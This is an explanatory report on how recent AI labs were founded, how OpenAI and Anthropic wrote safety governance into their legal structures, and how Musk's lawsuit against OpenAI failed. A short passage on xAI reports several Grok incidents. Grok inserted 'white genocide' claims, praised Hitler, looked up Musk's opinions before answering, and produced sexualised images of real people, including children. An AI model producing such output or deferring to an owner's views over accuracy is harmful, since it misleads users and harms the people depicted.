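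Globes describes SSI's model as able to learn continuously. An ordinary language model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers, stay fixed once training ends, and the model retains nothing from a conversation after it is over. SSI's model would change its weights while processing a document. Earlier attempts at this made models lose information or their safety training. Experts who spoke to Globes believed that SSI had solved this problem, but the report relied on rumour and on an anonymous company's model that a researcher had mentioned online. A model that keeps changing after its release would be harder to test for safety, because the tested version would soon be out of date.

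### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration, and founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Several OpenAI colleagues joined her, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, who had spent a few months at Anthropic in between. The lab is a public benefit corporation.

Murati's testimony shows that she distrusted Altman, but much less evidence suggests that she started her company because of a dispute over values. She helped bring Altman back and stayed at OpenAI for ten months after the crisis. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months, she reflected on his dismissal and argued that AI has too few structural checks. But she made this criticism of how the industry governs itself more than a year after founding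 the lab.

Thinking Machines Lab's announced values concern who gets to shape AI. In *Inkling* (2026), the lab gives its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". Inkling is the lab's first model with open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. A separate service, Tinker, lets customers adapt models to their own work. According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the lab admits that Inkling is not the best model available and built it for companies to customise.

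The lab's commitment to releasing its weights sets it apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the weights of their best models secret. It also suits a company that can't yet beat them on performance, since customers who want to modify a model may accept a slightly worse one. Even so, the lab has acted on this commitment, and releasing weights is hard to undo.

Several of Murati's colleagues have since left. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in October 2025, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. People who had left OpenAI on principle would probably have been slower to go back. Investors still seem confident in the lab. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the company was negotiating a new investment of $1 billion or more at a valuation of more than $40 billion.

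### xAI

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. Two weeks later he signed an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. xAI stood to benefit from such a pause because it had not yet trained anything.

In April 2023, Elon Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was teaching its models to be politically correct, which he considered a form of lying. He said he would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI" that tried to understand the universe. He also argued that such an AI would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. The argument is weak because curiosity about people does not imply concern for their welfare, just as scientists have often harmed the animals they found most interesting.

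Musk's quarrel with OpenAI's founders in 2017 and 2018 was about control and money. Political bias could not have been an issue then, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. xAI's identity therefore came from a later disagreement with a company Musk had already left, and it depended heavily on what OpenAI and Google were doing. He usually explained "truth-seeking" by giving examples of his rivals' bias.

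Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The status had placed few practical limits on a company he controlled, but it was one of the few formal commitments xAI had made. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company. The lab now operates as SpaceXAI.

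xAI's conduct fits its stated value poorly. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In June Musk criticised Grok for saying that right-wing political violence had been more common than left-wing violence, and said he was working on it. The next month, after xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler. The company apologised and removed the instruction. Users then found that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering controversial questions.

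Other evidence favours xAI. Grok's public answers often contradict Musk, and xAI published Grok's instructions after the May incident so that outsiders could check them. It has also released the weights of some older models. But when Musk disliked Grok's answers, he reserved the right to decide which ones counted as true. In January 2026 regulators in several countries began investigating Grok for producing sexualised images of real people, including children. This had little to do with truth, but it suggested that xAI's enthusiasm for fewer restrictions had outweighed its caution.

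### Labs that began without a quarrel

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on Llama, a family of language models. There is no public record of any of them leaving over values. They promised openness and a European alternative to the American labs. The company raised €105 million when it was about four weeks old.

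Mistral released the weights of its first model in September 2023 and let anyone use it commercially. In February 2024 it kept the weights of its best model private and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Critics accused it of abandoning openness, and the company replied that it needed revenue and would continue to release open models, which it has. Being French has held up better than openness as a source of identity, and American competitors can't copy it as easily. European governments and companies have grown warier of depending on American suppliers, and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025.

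DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund rather than an AI lab. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money. His researchers therefore had chips and no outside investors demanding revenue, a position much like the one SSI's founders wanted. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at solving problems step by step, along with a detailed account of how it worked.

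Liang has described publishing as part of DeepSeek's culture, and has said that Chinese companies should contribute new ideas instead of following others. Openness also helps a company that must compete with richer ones for staff and persuade foreigners to trust its work. American export controls, which restrict the chips Chinese companies can buy, gave DeepSeek an extra reason to emphasise efficiency. Its openness and Chinese identity reinforced each other, because its free models brought China prestige.

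Some later founders are betting on a scientific idea. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left around the beginning of 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and the computer scientist Richard Sutton had argued that models trained on human writing would run out of useful material, and that AI should learn mainly from its own trial and error. Klepper and Thompson had this kind of disagreement in mind, but DeepMind also works on learning by trial and error, and nobody has shown that it rejected Silver's plan.

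The scientific disagreement behind Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs is much better documented. Its founder, Yann LeCun, argued publicly for years while at Meta that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, even as the company spent more and more on them. He left in late 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world works. His case resembles that of the Spectra-Physics manager who left to develop the scanner laser his employer had decided against.

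### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, four of Google's best-known engineers, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. Dean was Google's chief scientist, and he and Vinyals had been leading the technical work on Gemini, Google's main AI model. They announced the company on the day Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind, so it was natural to suspect a quarrel.

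There is no evidence that a dispute led Jeff Dean to leave Google and start a new company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai tells staff that Dean wanted to try something new and that Google would be a founding investor and cloud supplier. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes the new company as independent. When asked at Stanford what he could do outside Google that he couldn't do inside it, Dean mentioned the focus of a small company and said that a small team with enough money could now rent computing power that only the largest companies used to own. Liu (2026), in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, adds that Dean did not criticise Google and that Pichai had reportedly met the departing group several times to persuade them to stay.

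A departure that looks friendly may still have involved a dispute. Google invests in Discovery Loop and supplies its cloud computing, so the founders have good reasons to be polite. Anthropic's founders had agreed not to disparage OpenAI, and most details of their quarrel took years to come out. But the Discovery Loop founders could plausibly have left for the reason Dean gave, without a hidden dispute, because investors had become willing to finance almost any group of famous AI researchers.

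The founders had come up with the idea only a few weeks earlier and had no staff or office, according to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026). Vinyals wrote that Dean, who had recruited him to Google 13 years before, was now challenging him to take the next leap. This fits Echambadi's view that people follow a ringleader more than an idea. In a message he published with Jacobs, Dean says the four have worked together for between 14 and 30 years.

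Discovery Loop aims to automate experiments by having an AI system propose an idea, test it, study the result and choose what to try next. The company will begin with machine learning research and be its own first customer. Le has admitted that current models are not very good at coming up with truly new ideas, so people will help at first.

If Discovery Loop's plan works, AI will help build better AI, a process that many safety researchers fear could get out of control. The company is nevertheless a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and its stated benefit is faster discovery. Founders can choose almost any benefit they like, so the legal form is a poor guide to how cautious a lab is.

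### What gives a new lab its identity

Opportunity explains when these labs were founded better than disputes do. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed investors that language models could attract a huge number of users, and Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all began within about eight months. The same money was available to all the founders, so opportunity does not explain the values they chose.

Whether a new lab defines itself by a dispute seems to depend on how much its product resembles an older lab's. Anthropic planned to build the same kind of model as OpenAI, so its founders had to explain why the world needed another such company, and they did so by citing their quarrel with OpenAI. Silver, LeCun and Dean could cite a different technical goal. Mistral and DeepSeek were building familiar models but could offer open weights and a different home country.

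Unlike the other labs, SSI has both a documented dispute behind it and an unusual research plan. Its founders' most distinctive promise was to shield their work from commercial pressure, which suggests that Sutskever's experience at OpenAI shaped the company, even if his technical ideas would have led him to start one anyway.

| Lab and founding year | Parent | Dispute | Announced value | Legal form | Latest position |
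|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2023 | None; Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 | Documented, first over control and later over political bias | Seeking truth | Benefit corporation until 2024; now part of SpaceX | Operates as SpaceXAI |
| Mistral, 2023 | DeepMind and Meta | None known | Openness and European independence | Ordinary company | Sells both open and private models |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | None known | Open research and Chinese innovation | Ordinary company | Known for its open-weight models |
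| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | OpenAI | Documented; its role in the founding is partly inferred | No product before safe superintelligence | Ordinary company | $7 billion raised by August 2026, with a first model expected |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | OpenAI | Distrust documented; a dispute over values only assumed | AI that people can adapt | Public benefit corporation | Released Inkling in July 2026 |
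| Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, 2025 | Meta | Documented, over science | AI that understands the physical world | Ordinary company | Early research |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | Google DeepMind | None known | Learning from experience | Ordinary company | Early research |
| Discovery Loop, 2026 | Google | None known | Faster scientific discovery | Public benefit corporation | Hiring its first staff in August 2026 |

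## How founders write their values into a company's legal structure

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive. Founders who want a principle to outrank profit can give the directors a different duty, or let someone other than the investors choose the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have done both. *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) calls this "aligned structuring" and contrasts it with the usual way of structuring a start-up.

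### OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped-profit company

A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money, pay good salaries and even control a business, but it can't hand out profits, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. If they don't, the state attorney general can take them to court. OpenAI incorporated in Delaware and works in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states.

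OpenAI's nonprofit form suited what the founders had announced in 2015, but it gave them no shares to sell. In 2019 they created a separate company, governed by the nonprofit's board, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. Investors had to accept that OpenAI's mission came first and that they might lose their entire investment. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

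OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and later investors were to have lower limits. Anything above the limit went to the nonprofit.

Suppose an early investor paid $10 million for 1 percent of everything the company would ever pay out, with her total capped at $1 billion. If the company pays out $60 billion, she receives $600 million and the cap makes no difference. The cap takes effect once total payouts exceed $100 billion. If the company pays out $500 billion, her 1 percent comes to $5 billion. She keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $4 billion.

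The cap would therefore limit early investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. It was meant to stop a few people from owning most of the wealth that AGI might create. However, The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI would let the cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would raise a limit of 100 times the original investment to almost 250 times after five years.

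### The 2025 restructuring

New investors wanted ordinary shares. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the two attorneys general and much public criticism, and completed the rest in October 2025. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group, and removed the caps. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

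Whether the foundation got a fair price depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and staff to a combined $1 trillion (the real total is not public). The foundation would have received only what came after the first $1 trillion, whereas now it gets 26 percent from the first dollar.

| Total OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
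|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $4 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.04 trillion |

On these numbers, the foundation is better off with shares up to about $1.35 trillion and worse off beyond that. It gave up most of its claim in the situation the cap was designed for. But it also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference.

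The foundation kept more power than a 26 percent stake would normally give it, because it appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a stricter duty than the law normally imposes on a PBC.

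The attorneys general obtained these terms in return for not opposing the restructuring. They also get advance notice of important changes in how OpenAI is governed, and they still supervise the foundation as they would any charity. They have no say in who runs the company or which models it releases.

When the restructuring took effect, the boards of the foundation and the company had almost the same members, including Altman, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The Delaware terms gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board.

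The terms may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the company's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit. Anthropic chose as its benefit to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

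The legal duty to "balance" shareholders' interests with the public benefit only weakly constrains the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware law protects directors' decisions that are informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless they are so bad that no person of sound judgment would have approved them. Directors may therefore give up a billion dollars to make a model safer, and shareholders will find it very hard to challenge them. But directors may also decide that the extra safety is not worth the money. They must still consider the public benefit and report to shareholders on it at least every two years.

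Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. Customers and members of the public can't, even if they believe a model has endangered everybody. At a listed PBC, the shareholders suing need 2 percent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, the day after trading began, so about 22,500 shares would have been enough. Most people couldn't afford that many, but a pension fund easily could. No attorney general supervises a PBC's purpose on the public's behalf, as one does for the foundation that controls OpenAI.

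No shareholder is publicly known to have won such a suit against a listed PBC. One reason is that there are few companies to sue. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) notes that PBCs rarely go public and that those that have are much smaller than Anthropic. A more lasting reason is that only investors can sue, and they are more likely to complain that a company is earning too little than that it is neglecting its public benefit.

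Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests that the PBC duty might lead some investors to value the stock less. If so, adopting the form costs founders something, though probably not much, since the directors decide how far to use the freedom it gives them. Shareholders can also normally abandon PBC status by majority vote if the board proposes it. xAI gave up its Nevada benefit corporation status within about a year.

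### Anthropic's trust

Because the PBC duty leaves so much to the directors, it matters who picks them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company created a special class of stock, Class T, at the end of a 2023 funding round and gave all of it to a trust. The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, as time passed and the company raised money. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

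The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, although Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of the four needs an additional approval. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. The trust must not give them a financial interest in the company.

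The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was empty at the time of the listing. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. None of the four made his name in AI safety, so on technical questions they would depend on advisers, Anthropic's staff or the directors they had chosen.

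### The founders' share and the other classes of stock

Just before the listing, Anthropic gave a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains how that share fits with the other classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
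| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

With 50.1 percent of the general vote, the founders can elect the other three directors and decide most other shareholder questions by themselves. Issuing more shares cannot dilute their majority. They also keep it if they give shares away, which matters because each founder has pledged to donate 80 percent of his or her stake. Together they also own roughly a tenth of the company through Class A. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, Anthropic justifies the arrangement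 by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after the share expires, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. Anyone trying to take over the company would have to win several elections in a row, and would still not control the seats the trust fills.

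In 2017, OpenAI's founders quarrelled over whether Musk should get initial control on the promise that it would fade. Anthropic's founders gave themselves a similar majority, but seven people share it, it does not cover most of the board, and the charter sets the condition that ends it. It has no fixed end date, however, and could last for decades if at least three of the founders stay.

### Ending or changing the trust

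Anthropic's outside counsel drafted its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they called this a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from 2024, objected that Anthropic had not published the details and that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

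The details were still hard to find in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the charter then in force and found no clause letting shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The writer concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

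The listing made the rule for dissolving the trust clearer, though accounts differ. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolution requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If NPR meant the general vote, the second condition would add nothing, because the founders always win that vote. The rule makes more sense if another group of shareholders has to agree, plausibly the employees, who hold special Class E stock.

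In either version, outside investors have lost power. Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could remove the trust, and investors made up a growing share of stockholders as Anthropic sold more stock. Now investors cannot remove the trust unless every founder agrees.

### A model the directors want to delay

Suppose a lab has finished a model that would bring in $1 billion a month. Some of its directors fear it could help criminals break into computer networks and want two more months of tests. Customers are waiting, and a rival is about to release a similar model.

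At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee can itself order the company to delay a model's release. Altman can object, but he has to comply. If he released the model anyway, the foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. This would require the foundation's board to support its committee, and that board has included Altman and others who run or oversee the company.

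Microsoft and the other shareholders would lose their share of $2 billion in revenue, and they have no vote to remove the foundation. They might sue, but the company's directors are supposed to disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide about safety. Shareholders have more leverage in the next funding round. Investors who pay in instalments can press a start-up to give safety lower priority before they make the next payment, a danger that Weiss described in an earlier paper.

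If the committee gave in to this pressure, the attorneys general could ask whether the foundation had neglected its purpose and, if the neglect was serious enough, go to court. A lawsuit would take far longer than two months, so they would have to rely mainly on the threat of one. The employees could also threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

At Anthropic, nobody outside the board can order a delay. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes a trust that can stop the company's decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They have to act through the directors they elect. According to loops, the trust gets advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives those directors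 time to intervene.

If the trust's four directors all favour the delay, they win by four votes to three. But they owe their duties to the company and may disagree with the trustees or one another. One of their seats may also be vacant. In early October 2026 one had been empty since May, leaving three directors on each side. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so if the vote had split evenly, Dario Amodei would have decided whether to release the model.

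If the seat is filled and the delay passes, the founders' 50.1 percent would be of little use, because shareholders do not vote on product releases and the founders already choose the other three directors. Amodei could stall or threaten to resign. The board could dismiss him, but it would have to consider how many of his co-founders and staff would leave with him.

The founders' remaining option is to end the trust. All seven would have to agree, so a single founder who sided with the trustees could prevent it. If all seven agreed and got the other shareholder votes they needed, they could presumably use their share to elect the whole board, which could release the model the same day. But organising a shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks, so a two-month delay might be nearly over by then. The founders would gain more from threatening to end the trust than from ending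 it.

Now suppose that the founders accept the delay and the outside shareholders are furious. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the listing and Google 13.4 percent, but neither has a general vote. Holders of Class A shares can vote, but they will lose. They can also sue, though they would be unlikely to win, or sell, which would lower the price of the shares that Anthropic's employees own. Suppliers have some influence through their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

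The structure also allows the opposite dispute, which critics seldom mention. If Amodei wanted to delay a model and the trust's four directors thought he was being too cautious, they could outvote him and replace him with someone who would release it. The trust protects its trustees' view of what the mission requires, which may include releasing models quickly.

### Would the trust do too little or too much?

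Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School and studies unequal voting rights, has made the best-known criticism of the trust. He told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Both groups own a lot of stock, so a delay that lowered the share price would cost them money. Writing about OpenAI in 2023, he had predicted that it would be hard to restrain the profit motive even with creative structures. Other legal scholars call employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", because a lab cannot operate without them and they have reason to care more about profit than about the mission.

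In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry about the people in charge of OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust, whom they describe as "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override investors and answer to nobody. Nobody can write a contract that pays these guardians for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure the benefit. They might therefore neglect the mission, or pursue it so clumsily that they damage both it and the company.

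Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company with guardians of this kind, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's "social mission". The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

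They put OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same category, because the board nearly destroyed the company in the name of its mission and many of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left. They think Anthropic has avoided such a disaster, perhaps because its investors could dismiss the guardians. They admit that this "kill switch" also makes the guardians less able to use their power.

Two failures are limited evidence for a theory, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's directors also fought over something their owner could give away to a third party. Directors who delay a lab's release do not face quite the same problem, although a rival may sell to the customers they turn away. Fried and Reiter make this last point themselves, and it is serious because a guardian at one lab does little for the public if the other labs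 have none.

They were also describing Anthropic before the listing, and they said the kill switch protected investors. If NPR has the current rule right, investors cannot use the switch without the founders, so it no longer protects investors and instead protects the founders against the trustees.

In the Harvard forum, Anthropic's lawyers, who designed the trust, argued that AI may soon be immensely powerful and that the companies developing it face few outside limits. Until governments act, a company can at least limit itself by giving power to people who gain nothing from a higher share price. This argument does not depend on the lawyers being neutral. A company that might be handling very dangerous technology should also have some way to remove its trustees, because trustees who pick their own successors could become foolish or captured.

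Tallarita's objection is strongest when the founders and staff agree. But if all seven founders and most employees wanted to release a model, they could threaten to resign together, and no charter could stop them. OpenAI's board had no failsafe above it in 2023 and still had to give way. The formal route would strengthen the position of Anthropic's founders by letting them keep the company's chips, models and contracts. The trust is more useful when the founders are divided, when only one of them wants to go ahead, or when the pressure comes from outside shareholders. Against those shareholders, it is about as strong as a private arrangement can be.

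These legal powers have not been seriously tested. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest that a lab should name the person who can stop a model and show that this power has worked, either in practice or in a test that outsiders observed. They write that an unused and untested power to stop a model "is a claim, not a fact". Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust are publicly known to have blocked a release that management wanted. This could mean that management has been careful enough, or that the committee and directors have been reluctant to object.

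## Musk v. OpenAI and the legal force of founding promises

OpenAI's founders made many of their promises in emails and a public announcement, years before the company had share classes or a public benefit corporation. In August 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in Oakland, California, arguing that those promises were legally binding. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue, and the court never decided whether the promises were binding.

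### When a gift becomes a trust

Musk mainly argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use the property for the donor's charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained the requirements for such a trust in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). The donor must show an intention to create a trust, the trust must contain property, and its purpose must be charitable.

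An ordinary gift to a charity does not create a trust. A hospital that receives money for its general purposes can spend it on anything within its mission, including a car park. But if the donor gives the money specifically for medical research, the hospital has to spend it on research.

OpenAI said that Musk had given money for its general purposes. Musk said he had given it on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source. These terms described what OpenAI already was, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not think that ruled out a trust, since a donor can give a research hospital money in trust for the medical research it already does. Musk still needed evidence that he had imposed the terms and hadn't merely approved of OpenAI as it was. Otherwise, any donor who approved of a charity's form could stop it from changing.

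A founding announcement is weak evidence by itself, because it describes the charity's intentions and a trust depends on the donor's. The founders' emails are better evidence, but they support both sides. Musk accepted Altman's plan for a foundation to own the technology, but within months he suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit. His "Yup" to Sutskever's email about becoming less open also makes it hard to believe that he donated on the condition that everything stay open source.

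Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and September 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. In late 2017 and early 2018, after he had given most of the money, Altman and Brockman assured him that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. Those assurances can't have been terms of the earlier gifts, though they could have applied to the nearly $10 million in rent he paid after leaving the board.

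Musk relied mainly on emails and his own testimony. A written gift agreement would have made his case much easier. In a 2005 California case, a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, and the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. UCLA took the money but failed to hire anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue.

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She therefore refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. But Fortune (2025) reports that she strongly indicated she would be inclined to block it if a trust existed. Her January 2026 ruling found enough evidence for a trial but did not find that Musk had created a trust.

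### What Musk claimed and what he wanted

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. Fortune (2026) reports that this left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The case also included his claim that Microsoft aided and abetted the breach.

To prove fraud, Musk would have had to show that he reasonably relied on a deliberate falsehood. Brockman's private journal was useful evidence of dishonesty, but reliance was harder to prove because Musk had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled". The trust claim did not require him to prove either.

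Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that one should, in fairness, give back. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had implicitly agreed to his terms and then profited from breaking them. In September 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He later testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion.

To win his claim against Microsoft, Musk had to show that the company actually knew about a breach of duty when it helped OpenAI. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read about OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered whether its big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Gonzalez Rogers thought this and other evidence justified a trial. But Scott had only raised a question, and OpenAI later assured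 Microsoft in their contracts that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else.

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's conversion and order payments to its nonprofit. Press reports put the sum at $130 billion to $150 billion, more than 3,000 times what he had donated. It was so large because he was claiming the gains from the alleged breach rather than a refund. Paying the nonprofit fitted his charitable trust theory, since such a trust exists to benefit the public.

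### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The surviving messages mostly support this. In September 2017, Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, which expressed an attitude rather than a permanent commitment. OpenAI also told Axios that it had spent Musk's donations "exactly as intended".

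OpenAI's lawyers then pointed to Musk's attempt in 2017 to control a for-profit OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk first demanded 90 percent of the company and later a smaller majority (Taha, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI could use this history to argue that Musk had never made nonprofit status a condition of his gifts, and that he should not win a case about conduct he had proposed himself. But a donor who proposes changing the terms of a gift has not necessarily agreed to let the recipients change them without him, and Musk had told his co-founders either to leave or to continue as a nonprofit.

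New India Abroad reports that OpenAI also called Musk "a frustrated commercial competitor". He had started xAI in 2023, the year before he sued. His motive has little bearing on whether OpenAI broke a promise, since a competitor can have a valid complaint. It matters more for judging the remedies, because removing OpenAI's leaders and undoing its restructuring would have helped xAI even if all damages had gone to charity.

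### The trial and the verdict

Gonzalez Rogers seated nine jurors on 27 April 2026. Potential jurors had strong opinions about the parties, and she said of Musk that "people don't like him", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine*. She noted that many disliked Altman too. The jury was only advisory, so she would make the final decision. If Musk won, she planned to consider remedies in a separate phase.

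Musk testified over three days and told the jurors that it was "not OK to steal a charity". Altman, Brockman, Nadella, Toner and McCauley also testified. Musk's lawyers spent a lot of time on Altman's 2023 dismissal, arguing that even OpenAI's directors had not trusted him.

The jurors deliberated from 8:30 to 10:23 on the morning of 18 May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. They unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted their finding and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes her as saying there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

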